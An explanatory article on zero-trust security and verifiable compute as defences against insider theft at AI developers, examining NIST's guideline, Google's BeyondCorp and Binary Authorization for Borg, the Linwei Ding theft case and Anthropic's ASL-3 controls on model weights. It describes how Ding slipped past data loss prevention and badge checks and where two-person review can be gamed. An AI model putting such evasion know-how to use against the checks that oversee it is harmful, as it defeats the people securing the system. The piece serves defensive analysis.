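# Zero-trust architectures for AI systems and the claim that verifiable compute reduces insider threat

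## Zero trust, verifiable compute and the claim about insiders

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every access request against policy, regardless of who makes it or where it comes from. Verifiable compute refers to methods that let a third party check what code ran, on what data and on what machine. The capitalised name, Verifiable Compute, refers to a product of the company EQTY Lab. Companies that sell these technologies, and some researchers, claim that the two together reduce insider threat at organisations that build or use AI systems. Insider threat means harm done through authorised access, whether by a dishonest employee, a careless one or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

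For AI companies, insider threats include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Some engineers need access to the weights to do their jobs, and defences that only keep outsiders out can't stop those engineers from copying them.

### Zero trust as NIST defines it

Company networks used to rely on a perimeter. A firewall kept strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach many machines and files. An intruder who got past the firewall could then move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. The standard account of the alternative, zero trust, is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207. It traces the idea to work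 at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, a group that argued in 2004 against relying on network location, and credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester.

The guideline sets out seven tenets, which its authors call an ideal that not every organisation will fully reach. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
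2. All communication needs securing, inside the office network as much as outside it.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource brings no access to another.
4. Policy is dynamic. It takes in the state of the account, the application and the device, and may take in behaviour, time and place.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
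6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and policy can demand them again during a session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

In a zero-trust architecture, the policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one security screening and then wait in a departure area where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust moves the screening as close as possible to each gate, which shrinks the trusted area behind it.

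### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to read a model checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Rose and colleagues describe the steps for an employee with a company laptop who wants to reach a human resources database, and the same steps apply to the engineer.

A program on her laptop forwards the request to the policy decision point, which uses several inputs. The request includes details such as the operating system version and the application in use. A staff database holds her privileges and the results of her login checks. A device inventory holds the laptop's expected state, which is compared with its actual state. The people responsible for the checkpoint set its access requirements, which might be a second login factor, a company-owned machine and membership of the team that trains this model. Outside threat intelligence feeds may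 also show that the laptop has been contacting servers known to control malware.

If the request passes, the policy decision point logs its approval and sends connection details, such as a session key, to the laptop and to a gateway in front of the storage system. The gateway is part of the policy enforcement point. An encrypted connection opens and stays open until the work is finished, the session times out or a security alert arrives.

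Under a strict decision rule, a request must meet every criterion, while under a scoring rule the system adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Organisations can apply either rule to each request alone or also consider the person's recent history. Rose and colleagues prefer using history. In their example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and the system may send an alert if she suddenly opens more than 100.

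That example applies poorly to weights, because stealing a staff database takes many unusual requests, while stealing a model may take a single ordinary one. An engineer who reads a checkpoint every week and steals the fourth leaves the same access record as an honest colleague until she moves the file somewhere it should not go. The policy enforcement point cannot stop that transfer, since it cannot apply policies beyond its own place in the flow of traffic. Stopping it requires other controls, such as an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The developer can also grant narrower permissions from the start. If the engineer only needs test scores, she can start the test inside the data centre and receive the scores without a copy of the weights reaching her laptop.

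Rose and colleagues write that zero trust, properly implemented alongside other good practice, reduces the risk of an attacker gaining broad access through stolen credentials or an insider attack. They expect it to keep a compromised account away from resources outside its normal purview. But they acknowledge that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account has permission to access, and that accounts with valuable permissions then become the attackers' main targets.

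Administrators are harder to guard against because anyone who can configure the policy decision point may be able to make unapproved changes to its rules. The guideline calls for monitoring the component, logging every change and auditing the log, but these measures detect a bad change only after someone has made it. Two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, could prevent the change unless the two are working together.

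### What there is to misuse

SP 800-207 is a general guideline for office networks. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint without peer review, points out that SP 800-207 does not mention model artifacts, the origin of training data or attacks on a model in use. The preprint proposes separate controls for data, models, training pipelines and the service that answers users. An insider at an AI developer, or at a customer that builds a product on the developer's model, could misuse at least the following:

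- **Model weights.** Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied their protection for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote that study, gives its count of 38 distinct attack vectors, open to attackers who range from opportunistic criminals to states.
- **Training data.** An insider can copy it, or can alter it. Planted samples can change how the finished model behaves.
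- **Training code, and the know-how around it.** RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack vectors against the techniques that make models better. These techniques sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, though not hopelessly so.
- **System instructions.** This is the text that the operator of an AI product places ahead of every conversation to set the model's behaviour. An insider who edits it changes the product for every user without touching the weights.
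- **User prompts.** People type medical, legal and commercial secrets into AI systems. The insider may work for the developer while the victim is a customer, or a customer's customer.

A company that rents access to a model over the internet usually holds no weights. Its insiders can reach system instructions, prompts and any company documents connected to the model. Even perfect protection of weights might therefore leave most organisations that use AI with the same insider problem as before. A gateway also cannot protect know-how that an employee has already learned.

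### Three kinds of insider

Surveys often divide insider incidents into three types: those caused by a malicious insider who means to do harm or to profit, those caused by a careless insider who breaks a rule or makes a mistake, and those in which an outsider uses an employee's credentials. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by DTEX, a vendor of insider-risk software, uses this division.

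CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, classifies insider threats differently. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. It separates negligence from accident, treats collusion with outsiders as a kind of malicious threat, and adds a third-party category for contractors and vendors. It has no separate heading for stolen accounts. Under CISA's definition, an employee who opens an infected attachment is an accidental insider, and a thief who then uses her password is an outsider. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) explicitly includes attacks by such thieves. Analysts using the two definitions could therefore count different numbers of insider incidents for the same company in the same year.

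The division also matters for controls. A second login factor hinders someone who has only a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can complete the login with her own phone. Least privilege limits the damage in all three cases. Carelessness can pass every check. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

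Investigators also often cannot tell which kind of insider they are looking at. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. He would also count AI agents as insiders. CISA's revised insider-threat guide covers the use of AI to deceive employees but, on SecureWorld's reading, leaves out AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* dates the revised guide to 9 September 2026.

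### Three kinds of verifiable compute

Attestation lets a remote party check that a machine is running the expected software before handing something over. That party might be a customer about to send a prompt, or a server about to release the key that decrypts the weights. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software loaded into the machine, and an attestation is a statement of that measurement signed with a key in the hardware. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to prevent even the machine's administrator from reading or altering its memory. Together they can shut out a curious administrator, provided that the approved software has no function for exporting secrets and the chip maker has implemented the protections correctly.

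A provenance certificate is a signed record of the data, code and model that went into a computation. Auditors, buyers, regulators and investigators can later use it to check whose key signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. It does not show whether the inputs were any good. If an insider poisons a dataset before the system hashes it, the certificate will accurately record which dataset was used but will not reveal that it was poisoned.

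A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model's output was computed correctly. A developer first publishes a commitment *c*, a value that ties it to one set of weights *w* without revealing them. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the developer can then prove that it knows some *w* that matches *c* and for which *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*, where *f* is the computation that the model performs. Anyone who has *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof can check this without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's machines. A user would learn, for instance, that nobody had swapped the promised model for a cheaper one, but not how many other people have a copy of *w*.

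All three share that last gap, because a thief who runs stolen weights on his own computer needs no attestation, certificate or proof. Verifiable compute helps against theft only when something depends on a successful check, as when a key server refuses to release a key to machines that are not approved. It is better suited to guarding against tampering, such as altered data or code, or a substituted model.

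The threat table in *Zero Trust for AI Systems* fits this reading. It lists small network segments, least privilege, behaviour monitoring and attribute-based access rules as defences against insiders, with access logs and privilege reviews as the evidence. It lists TEE attestation under nation-state attackers, and provenance records under supply-chain attacks and data poisoning. These categories overlap, since an insider can poison data or work for a foreign state. But even though the framework includes both technologies, it relies mainly on access control and monitoring to address ordinary insider misuse.

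### Preventing, detecting, recording

A control can prevent an act by making it fail, detect it soon enough for someone to respond, or record it by preserving evidence for later review. In the engineer's case, prevention is a refused request, detection is an alert to the security team, and recording is a log entry that an investigator finds eight months later. Of the three, only the refused request is certain to keep the weights where they are.

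Security catalogues make similar distinctions. *Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks* (Menard, Reyes and Bateman, 2025) uses a list of countermeasures from MITRE, an American research organisation. Its headings include hardening, which makes an attack take more effort and is generally done before the system goes into operation; isolation, which puts barriers inside the system; detection, which identifies unauthorised activity; and eviction, which removes the attacker. The list has no separate heading for plain record-keeping.

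The same technology can prevent an act or only record it, depending on what happens when a check fails. An attestation can prevent an act if a key server requires it before releasing a key, but it is only a record if it goes into an archive that nobody reads. Records may still deter people, since an employee who knows that a log will identify her has a reason to behave. This is plausible, but it is a claim about human behaviour that cryptography cannot establish.

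### A version of the claim that someone could test

Gary Barlet, public sector technology chief at the security vendor Illumio, makes the usual case for zero trust in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. He argues that barriers between systems can restrict an attacker who has stolen credentials, and that continuous checks on behaviour can catch access that is valid but unusual for the user. The argument is sensible and follows from how the controls work, but Barlet doesn't compare the number of incidents with and without them.

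A testable claim would have to look more like this invented one: "Over five years, developers that require two people to authorise every export of weights have half as many unauthorised copies by employees, per 1,000 people with access per year, as similar developers without the rule."

The control has to be specific because two companies that both report having adopted zero trust may share very few controls. Rose and colleagues call zero trust a set of guiding principles, and when they surveyed vendors in 2020, they found no single product that supplied all the components. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide made with 24 collaborators, describes several example implementations.

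The comparison has to be fair because companies seldom change one thing at a time. A firm that installs new access controls after a scare may also hire investigators, retrain its staff and dismiss a few people. Anyone who only compares the counts from before and after would attribute the effects of all these changes to the software.

The type of incident matters because mishaps far outnumber thefts. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports an average of 13.8 incidents of negligence or error per organisation per year in the Ponemon survey. A tool that halved those incidents would sharply reduce the total even if it prevented no model thefts.

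Published figures most easily go wrong in the denominator, the number of people or systems at risk. The same survey covers 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident in the past year. A company whose controls prevented every such incident could not have been in the sample. The headline on DTEX's page for the *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* is that companies with an insider-risk programme "avoid 7 incidents". To test that, one would need to know the comparison group, the number of staff and the period covered. An insider-risk programme is also not the same as zero trust.

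The measurement period matters because better monitoring finds incidents that used to go unnoticed, so a control that works may raise the number of recorded incidents in its first year. Attackers also adapt. Rose and colleagues expect some of them to target the second login factor and others to target the parts of a company that still rely on a perimeter. A short study of the protected part alone would miss both changes.

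The claims "can limit misuse" and "has reduced incidents" therefore need different evidence. To check the first, a tester can log in as the engineer, request a checkpoint that her role does not cover and see whether the system refuses. A few days of such attempts by skilled testers can teach a developer a great deal about its controls. Checking the second requires counting real incidents in comparable groups. NIST had no such count in 2020, when Rose and colleagues wrote that measures of zero trust's success over older strategies still needed to be developed.

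Counting thefts of weights at a single company may be a nearly hopeless way to tell whether a control works. If, for illustration, 500 people at a developer have access and one theft occurs per 5,000 person-years, the expected number of thefts is 0.1 a year, or 0.3 over three years. If thefts occur independently, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, even without a new control. If the developer then installed a control that stopped every theft, it could rule out the old rate at the usual 95% confidence level only after a theft-free period in which the old rate would have produced about three thefts. That would take 15,000 person-years, or 30 years at this company, assuming it noticed every theft. Pooling records across many developers would shorten the wait. Counting something more frequent, such as blocked attempts or unneeded permissions, would also shorten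 it, but a researcher would then have to show that these rise and fall with actual theft.

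## Google's internal access controls and the Linwei Ding theft

Google began redesigning how its employees access internal systems about ten years before NIST published SP 800-207, and it has described the results in a series of papers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's confidential files about AI supercomputers for almost a year. Both the controls and the theft are unusually well documented, so we can examine why each control failed to stop him.

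### BeyondCorp

BeyondCorp is Google's zero-trust system for employees. According to the BeyondCorp web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, Google started the work after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack on the company in 2009. Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* gives the familiar weakness of perimeters as the reason Google stopped relying on a privileged internal network.

*BeyondCorp*, a later paper on the rollout by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, describes the replacement, in which Google treats its own office network as no more trustworthy than the public internet. An employee's access to an internal application depends on who she is, which device she is using and the state of that device. The system sorts access into tiers, so a laptop with missing security updates might, for example, open the canteen menu but not the source code. Google reports that most of its employees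 use BeyondCorp every day.

These checks defend well against a stranger with a stolen password, who would also need an approved device. They confirm that a known person is using a healthy machine, and they can restrict her to the applications her job requires, but they can't determine what she intends to do with a document she has opened.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

An employee who cannot open customers' records directly might still write or alter a program that can. Google built a second system, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), to prevent this. Borg is the software that schedules Google's programs, called jobs, across clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. BAB checks where a job's code came from before Borg starts it.

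Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes four steps that come before the check. Suppose a dishonest engineer on a photo storage service wants to add a few lines of code to copy customers' pictures to a place she controls.

1. **Code review.** Most of Google's source code sits in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve a change to it. Somebody else therefore has to read her lines and accept them.
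2. **Verifiable build.** She can't compile the program on her own laptop and hand over the result. An isolated build system turns the source code into a binary, the form that a machine can run. It also signs a certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the binary. If she alters the binary afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. **Containerised deployment.** The binary goes into a container, a package that holds what the program needs to run, and Borg runs the container as a job. The job's settings pass through the same review as the code, so she can't change the program's behaviour with an unreviewed option at launch.
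4. **Service identity.** The job runs under the identity of the photo service and uses cryptographic credentials to prove that identity to other services. Only the employees responsible for running the service can deploy jobs under its identity.

The owners of each service write a policy that specifies which code and settings may run under its identity. Policy changes are code changes, so a second person has to review them. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it with BAB. If the job does not meet the policy, the controller withholds its credentials and Borg does not start it, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. In NIST's terms, BAB is the policy decision point and the controller is the policy enforcement point. The signed build certificate is a provenance certificate, and because Borg acts on it before the program runs, it can prevent misuse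 as well as record it.

After a job launches, BAB checks it against the latest policy at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if it no longer complies. It also keeps an audit trail for investigators. Google keeps these records for its own teams, whereas Apple publishes a log of the software it releases for its Private Cloud Compute service.

Google allows several exceptions to the check. In an emergency, a developer can override it and run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a reason, and BAB records a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. In rare cases, a service can opt out at launch if its owners justify the exemption. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies. Google also admits that it often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make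 to the open source code it imports.

Google makes an exception for machine learning code because it considers human review before deployment a poor fit for iterative development, in which researchers may change a program many times while they experiment. Google writes that alternative controls compensate for the missing review, but its paper does not describe them. An AI developer that copied BAB as published would therefore have to work out how to protect the research code closest to its models.

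### The insider risk Google had in mind

Google built BAB explicitly to protect against insiders. In a blog post announcing the paper, Google (2019) counted both malicious employees and stolen employee accounts as insider risk. According to the paper, the same limits also apply to someone given too much access by mistake. BAB restricts "unilateral" access, meaning anything that one person, or one stolen account, can do without a colleague's approval. It does not aim to stop two engineers who conspire, one writing the bad code and the other approving it.

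The 2019 post also said that adopting BAB had allowed Google to "reduce insider risk". The paper supports this with a convincing explanation of the mechanism. If the photo engineer needs a reviewer, she has fewer ways to act alone. But the paper gives no count of insider incidents before and after adoption, so it is evidence that BAB can limit misuse, but not of how much misuse it has stopped. Google was still presenting BAB as current practice in November 2025, in a series on the company's security (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

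### What Ding could open, and what he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software platform of its supercomputing data centres. He helped write the software that lets graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run many AI models, work efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

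Prosecutors alleged that Ding began uploading such information to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued, with breaks, until 2 May 2023. Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, wrote to him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large AI models. Zhisuan said of Google's computing platform in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

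The trade secrets in the case covered how to build and run Google's tensor processing units (its own AI chips), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

Counts of the material Ding took vary by source, date and unit. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he took more than 500 unique files, and the February 2025 version raised the figure to more than 1,000. At the opening of the trial, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding had transferred over 14,000 files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports 14,000 pages instead. After the verdict, the department referred to more than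 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The legal argument centred on 105 documents that prosecutors said were trade secrets.

The difference between 1,000 and 14,000 matters for detecting such a theft by volume. The uploads ran over 346 days, so 1,000 files would average about three a day, which would be hard to tell from ordinary work, while 14,000 would average about 40. He seems to have worked in batches, which these averages hide, but if the lower figure is right, an alarm like the one in NIST's staff-records example might never have sounded.

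### How Google found out

Google first noticed an upload by Ding on or soon after 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictments why Google noticed this upload but not the earlier ones. On 8 December, Ding told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from his job. He did not mention his earlier uploads in 2022 and 2023.

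Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. If both dates are right, he downloaded them after Google had questioned him and accepted his statement.

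Google uncovered the scheme through information from outside its access controls. On about 29 December, it learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

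Google therefore had evidence of the first upload for about 19 months before acting on it. A search of Ding's history on 8 December would have found that evidence and contradicted his statement. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a company of Google's size must deal with many odd uploads that turn out to be harmless. Still, although Google had recorded the theft, detecting it depended on someone having a reason to look at the records.

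### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury deliberated for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

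Only the trade-secret convictions from that verdict still stand. In June, District Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding on those counts or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August, the judge acquitted Ding of all the espionage counts. He wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that there was no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. The Justice Department's January announcement of the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage is therefore out of date, though it is still widely repeated.

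On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had sought nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

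Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### Why the controls let him through

The indictments describe Google's safeguards in some detail because prosecutors had to show that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Google identified every device before letting it join the corporate network, and it required every employee to use a second login factor. BeyondCorp makes these kinds of checks, and Ding passed them because he was who he claimed to be and was using the laptop Google had issued to him.

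Ding's job might also have given him access under least privilege. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding's duties did. His lawyers countered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that the company labelled its confidential material incoherently. The two accounts may partly concern different files, since he copied far more than the 105 documents at issue. The jury's verdict means that Google's measures were reasonable enough for the law, which requires less than giving each person only what a task needs. If the defence's number is even roughly right for some of the files, narrower permissions would have protected those files from many people, but not necessarily from Ding.

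Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) was not relevant to the theft, because it checks programs before they run in production, and nothing in the charges suggests that Ding ran one to get the documents. He opened files that he was allowed to read. A company can require a second engineer to approve every line of production code and still let each engineer read its supercomputer designs without anyone else's approval.

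Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied the contents of the original files into another program on his laptop and uploaded newly made documents instead, which according to the indictment helped him avoid immediate detection. The system may have been less likely to flag a new document than a known confidential file, though prosecutors did not explain how it assessed them.

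The remaining safeguards depended on Ding or a colleague being honest. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access from certain countries, including China, but Ding still made the 2 December upload from there. The company also compared login locations with badge records and alerted its security team to mismatches, but a colleague was carrying Ding's badge, so the records did not show where Ding was. Google's employment agreement prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business, but Google could enforce this rule only if it found out about the work.

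An egress limit might have slowed Ding, but text and diagrams take up little space, so a cap loose enough for normal office work would probably have allowed the transfers. Such limits work better for model weights because the files are so large. Attestation would have added little protection, since the laptop was genuine and Ding used it as a normal user would.

### Two-person authorisation in numbers

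BAB's code review is a form of two-person authorisation, which Anthropic also requires for access to its model weights. A rough calculation can show how much this requirement helps. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 engineers can each carry out a harmful action alone, such as running a program that copies customers' data. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning against the company, and whoever turns makes one attempt, which succeeds. If the engineers turn independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in a year is

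1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

Now suppose a second person must approve the action, and that reviewers miss 20% of bad requests. Each engineer's yearly chance of succeeding falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the company's chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.2)^1000 ≈ 18%.

That is a large improvement for one rule, but nearly all of it depends on how carefully the reviewers read.

| Bad requests that reviewers miss | Chance of at least one success in a year |
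|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 63% |

In the bottom row of the table, reviewers approve everything. The company still has a two-person rule, and an auditor would find two names on every change, but the risk is the same as without the rule. A survey that recorded only whether companies had such a rule would group the top and bottom rows together.

The average miss rate can also be misleading. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers approve everything unread and the rest catch every bad request. The average is still 20%, and the company's risk is still 18% if it assigns reviewers at random. But if engineers choose their own reviewers and know who is careless, a dishonest engineer can get every bad request approved, and the risk goes back to 63%. Random assignment would help, but the reviewer has to understand the code, which may leave only a few candidates.

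Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If a dishonest engineer can try three times, and each review has a separate 20% chance of missing the problem, her chance of getting through at least once is about 49%. The company's yearly risk rises from 18% to about 39%. The company therefore needs to treat a rejected request as a possible warning. If reviewers send bad code back for correction, as they do with honest mistakes, she loses only a little time and can try again.

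The formula also assumes that the second person is independent of the first. In Ding's case, a colleague scanned his badge at his request, and according to prosecutors the colleague was his former intern. Badge scanning is a different kind of control from review, but reviewers are also colleagues, and they may owe the author a favour, work under her, or trust her after years on the same team.

Even a perfect reviewer cannot stop an action that needs no approval. Suppose that half of the engineers who turn malicious want to run a harmful program, which a colleague must approve, and the other half want documents that they are allowed to read and copy without approval. If reviewers miss 20% of bad requests, the chance that at least one engineer of either kind succeeds is about 45%. If reviewers miss nothing, it is still about 39%, all of it from the documents. The share of engineers who avoid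 review would probably grow, because people who know that code needs approval can look for something valuable that doesn't.

Requiring a second person's approval every time someone opens a design document would close that gap, but engineers read such documents all day, and their colleagues would soon approve requests without looking. Reducing the number of people who can open the most valuable files is more practical. With the same invented 0.1% chance per reader, cutting the number of readers from 1,000 to 100 lowers the yearly risk of a theft from 63% to just under 10%. However, Ding might well have been one of the 100, because he wrote software for the machines that the documents described.

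## Anthropic's controls on access to model weights

Model weights are easier to guard than design documents because few people need to open them and the files are so large that copying them takes time. Anthropic relies on both facts. Its main public account of these controls is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which came out with its model Claude Opus 4.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the protections as a precaution. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without Anthropic's filters, so half of the standard concerns weight theft.

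Anthropic's ASL-2 standard calls for a zero-trust architecture that admits only approved devices. For ASL-3, the next and stricter standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls.

### How an employee reaches the weights

An engineer at Anthropic who needs to inspect a checkpoint goes through two-person authorisation, which Anthropic calls two-party control. She first proves her identity with a hardware key, a small physical device she must have with her. She then writes down why she needs access, and a second person has to approve the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

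The hardware key stops an attacker who has only an employee's password. An attacker who takes over the whole account still needs a colleague's approval. Because access expires, fewer people have it at any moment, so the security team has less to watch. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to weights and give researchers tools that work without direct access to them. It still publishes these plans in its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026).

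If the engineer is dishonest, the control is only as good as the colleague's judgement, as with code review at Google. The colleague's task may be even harder than a code reviewer's, because a reviewer can read the harmful lines, while a request to debug a model looks the same whether or not the engineer plans to copy it. The ASL-3 report does not give the number of requests that colleagues refuse.

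Employees' laptops can run only programs on an allow-list. Together with monitoring software, this blocks what Anthropic calls less sophisticated malware, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over an employee's machine. A dishonest employee may not need unapproved software, since a browser can upload files.

Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviewers, every change is cryptographically signed, and specific teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. To detect intruders, the company uses central logs, automated alerts and honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The 2024 plans included decoys made of fake model weights. These could catch an insider who looks for files outside her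 job, but not one who takes the real weights she works with.

Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and recommended improvements. Anthropic also hires testers to simulate attacks. It did not include their results in its report, but it listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still had to reduce.

### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 covers "basic" insider risk and excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines these terms by access to the systems that process model weights, although the words suggest a difference in skill.

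| Employee | ASL-3 security standard |
|---|---|
| Has no access to these systems and cannot request it | Covered |
| Can request temporary access | Left out |
| Has persistent access | Left out |
| Compromised by a state | Left out |

The engineer in the example is therefore a sophisticated insider, because she can request access, and so is everyone else who uses two-person authorisation to reach the weights for their own work. Two-person authorisation applies to people the standard does not promise to stop, but it still serves the standard's purpose when an outside criminal hijacks one of their accounts. The standard would not cover an Anthropic employee who had the same kind of access to weights that Ding had to Google's secrets.

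Until 14 May 2025, the policy's exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect that day, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it amended only a footnote, but it explicitly put an engineer who steals weights for her own profit out of scope. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month.

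Anthropic said it left out targeted attacks by states because testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That may be true of a government with its own weapons scientists, but it is a poor reason to leave out an employee acting alone, who could sell the weights to a criminal or terrorist group. The standard is supposed to keep weights from such groups. In its announcement of ASL-3, Anthropic said it would continue to improve protection against more sophisticated insiders.

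It is also unclear how the definition treats staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. The standard lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, and Anthropic separately requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats.

### The policy in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

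The strictest requirement on insiders is one of the industry recommendations. Once AI could replace all of a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, the developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access" could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The recommended restrictions also apply to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

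For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development activity in one place and use AI to search the logs for threats, including concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. Searching the logs without waiting for a tip is a sensible aim after Google's experience with Ding. It would help detect an insider, but it would not prevent employees from using access they already have. Anthropic also planned ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and had launched them by April 2026.

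Outsiders have limited ways to check Anthropic's progress. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes both for their transparency but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but will not check outcomes, such as whether fewer insiders misused their access.

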